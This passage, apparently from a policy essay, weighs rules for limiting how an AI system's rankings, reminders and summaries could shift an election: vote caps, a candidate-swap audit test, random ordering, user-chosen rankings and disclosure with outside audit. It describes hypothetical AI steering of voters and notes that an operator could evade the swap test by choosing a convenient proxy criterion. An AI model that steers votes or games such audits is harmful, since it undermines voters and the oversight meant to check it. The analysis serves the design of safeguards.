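| Cap on the total shift | The AI may change the margin by at most 0.05 points | At most 5,000 votes, if anyone can enforce it |
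| Equal treatment | Swapping the candidates must swap how the AI treats them | None if the tilt depends on the candidate, still 40,000 if it depends on article length |
| Random order | A separate coin toss for each reader decides which side comes first | Typically about 280 votes, in either direction |
| User choice | Readers choose among several rankings | About 30,000 votes if 76% keep a tilted default |
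| Disclosure and audit | The operator labels any tilt and opens its records to outsiders | About 23,000 votes with a banner, 14,000 with labels on every article |

### A cap on the total shift

This clause limits the net effect on the election rather than the effect on each voter. Unlike the person-level cap, it allows accurate answers that change many votes, as long as the changes roughly cancel out.

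The clause would stop the tilted list, selective reminders and withheld summaries, since it applies to the effect, whatever the method. It would not protect a very close race. In an election with 10 million votes, a margin as close as Florida's in 2000 would be about 900 votes, well within a cap of 5,000.

The cap would also forbid some answers that voters need. Suppose A's tax plan contains a serious mistake, and A loses 30,000 votes because the AI answers questions about it accurately. The AI would break the cap by being honest and useful, and could comply only by hiding the mistake or finding something equally damaging about B.

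The cap would also be nearly impossible to check. A 5,000-vote change in the margin means 2,500 of the million undecided voters switched, or 0.25%. An experiment that could reliably detect a difference that small would need about 1.25 million people, more than the number of undecided voters.

### Equal treatment of rival options

Equal treatment can mean that each side gets the same exposure, such as five articles each and the same average position. It can also mean that the AI follows the same rule for both sides. An auditor can test for the second kind by swapping the candidates throughout the material. If *x* is the material, *r*(*x*) is what the AI shows and *s* swaps the candidates, the test is

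*r*(*s*(*x*)) = *s*(*r*(*x*)).

An AI fails this test if it lists A's articles first because they are A's. The test doesn't require any votes or polls, and an auditor can run it thousands of times before the campaign begins.

An AI that lists shorter articles first passes the test, even if A's articles happen to be shorter and the effect on the vote is the same. The test detects crude deliberate steering, but an operator can get around it by searching for a criterion that produces the result it wants, as some owners of airline reservation systems did.

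Equal treatment also doesn't guarantee equal effects. Suppose A and B each have 5 million supporters, and a reminder to vote brings out four extra voters per 1,000 on A's side but two on B's. Reminding everybody would give A a net gain of 10,000 votes.

Requiring equal exposure would prevent the problem with short articles, but it would have larger drawbacks. A candidate with hardly any support would get as much attention as the favourites, and a false claim would get as much as its correction. Someone would also have to decide which options are rivals, which is harder in a market with thousands of options than in a referendum with two.

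### Random or alternating order

Using a coin toss to set the order for each reader removes the advantage of coming first. About half the undecided voters would see A's articles first, and about 10,000 people would switch in each direction. The switches would not cancel exactly. Their net number has a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.02), or about 141 votes, which changes the margin by about 280. That is less than 1% of the tilted list's effect, though it could still decide a very close race.

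The coin tosses have to be separate. If the AI tossed one coin for the whole country, the toss would favor neither candidate in advance, but it would be worth 40,000 votes to the candidate who won it.

Random order requires no estimate of how anybody would have voted, and it is easy to audit from the pages alone. Similarly, if the AI can send only a million reminders, it can choose the recipients by lottery.

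The clause does not regulate which articles are in the list. If eight of the ten support A, most readers will still see a page that largely supports A after the articles are shuffled. Even a balanced list can shift opinion, as alternating results did in the laboratory.

The main drawback of the shuffling clause is that it would make most searches less useful. The drafter could limit shuffling to questions about an upcoming vote, or to articles of about equal quality. But whoever decides which questions or articles qualify would then have some of the power the clause was meant to remove.

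An assistant that gives one answer instead of a list poses an even harder problem. It can randomize whose arguments come first, but it needs another way to decide which arguments to leave out.

### Rankings that users choose

The DSA already requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling the user. A stronger rule would let people choose among rankings from different suppliers.

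If the million undecided voters were split evenly among ten rankings, each as biased as the tilted list but in an independent direction, the biases would partly cancel. The margin would typically change by about 12,600 votes instead of 40,000. No single operator would control the result either, which matters more to those who object to unchecked power.

But most people keep what they are given. Before the experiment on X in 2023, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed although a chronological one was available. If the same share of undecided voters kept the tilted list and the rest chose untilted ones, the margin would still change by 30,400 votes. The menu of rankings also needs a first item and a default, so the AI still has some influence over what people choose.

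Even among users who do choose a ranking, some will pick one that shows them only views they already agree with. A ranking that pushes down hostile posts or false stories can protect only those who select it. If a guardian AI produced all the rankings, they could share its biases, and users would have little real choice.

### Disclosure with outside audit

If warnings reduced the effect as much as they did in the laboratory, the tilted list would still change the margin by about 23,000 votes with a banner above the articles and about 14,000 with a label on each article.

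An outside auditor with complete records could also find selective reminders and missing summaries, which labels on articles would not reveal. An operator who expected such an audit would probably be more careful. The DSA partly provides for this by requiring the largest services to pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

But audits may come too late. Nobody will rerun an election because an auditor finds a tilted list six months later, particularly when the auditor can't prove that the tilt changed the winner. And an operator who admits to a tilt would comply with the disclosure part of the clause, so the clause has to come with a rule about which tilts are allowed.

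Audits can reduce users' privacy. Records detailed enough to show that an AI sends reminders to only some users also show who asked it about abortion or taxes, and an audit gives another organization this information about millions of people. If the operator has to publish its exact formula for choosing articles, campaigns will write articles to suit it.

### When neutrality requires steering

A rule that the AI must have no effect on the vote would be simpler, but whether the AI complies could depend on what its behavior is compared with. Every order, and even a refusal to answer, has some effect compared with the alternatives.

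Suppose that without any AI, the undecided voters would read newspapers that lean slightly towards B, and 49% of them would choose A. With the AI's articles in random order, 50% would. With last year's version of the AI, 51% would, and with the tilted list, 52% would. The tilted list then changes the margin by 60,000 votes compared with no AI, 40,000 compared with random order, and 20,000 compared with last year's version.

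If the drafter compares against a world without AI, even the random order changes the margin by 20,000 votes and breaks the cap of 5,000. To comply, the AI would have to tilt its list towards B, reproducing the slant of newspapers that people no longer read. Random order is a better comparison because someone can produce it and it favours nobody in advance, but choosing it means accepting that the AI will change some results.

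A rule that tells the AI to keep the *result* the same is worse. If newspapers accurately reported a scandal in the last week and A lost 30,000 votes, the AI would have to win them back. It would have to oppose every campaign, news story and change of mind that shifted the result, which is far more interference than the tilted list.

The clause should therefore limit only what the AI itself contributes. Even then, a numerical cap can't distinguish correcting a lie from tilting a list. Suppose the scandal is false and was spread by fake accounts, and voters ask the AI whether it is true. An accurate answer brings 20,000 of them back to A, which changes the margin by exactly as much as the tilted list did. The swap test does distinguish the two cases, because an AI that corrects lies about A would do the same for B.

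This is a reason for the rules to focus mainly on how the AI makes its choices. A clause might read: *the AI may not choose the ranking, timing or availability of information for its effect on a vote, and it must treat the rival sides by the same published rules.* This would cover the tilted list, the selective reminder and the missing summary, while still letting the AI answer questions about taxes. A measured shift above some threshold could then be a reason to investigate, but would not itself be a violation.

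By-products remain a problem. An AI that is forbidden to consider its effect on the vote might never notice that its preference for short articles helps A. If it were allowed to check, it would know which changes help whom, and leaving the order alone would also become a choice. It seems safer to have a separate auditor check for these effects and to use random order wherever doing so reduces usefulness only slightly.

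Suppose the auditor finds the preference for short articles a week before the vote. Whether the operator corrects it or leaves it could decide if A gets up to 20,000 extra votes, so either choice favours someone. An operator who decides after seeing the polls will look partisan whatever the reason. A rule for such cases, published before anyone knows which candidate it will help, would at least remove the operator's discretion.
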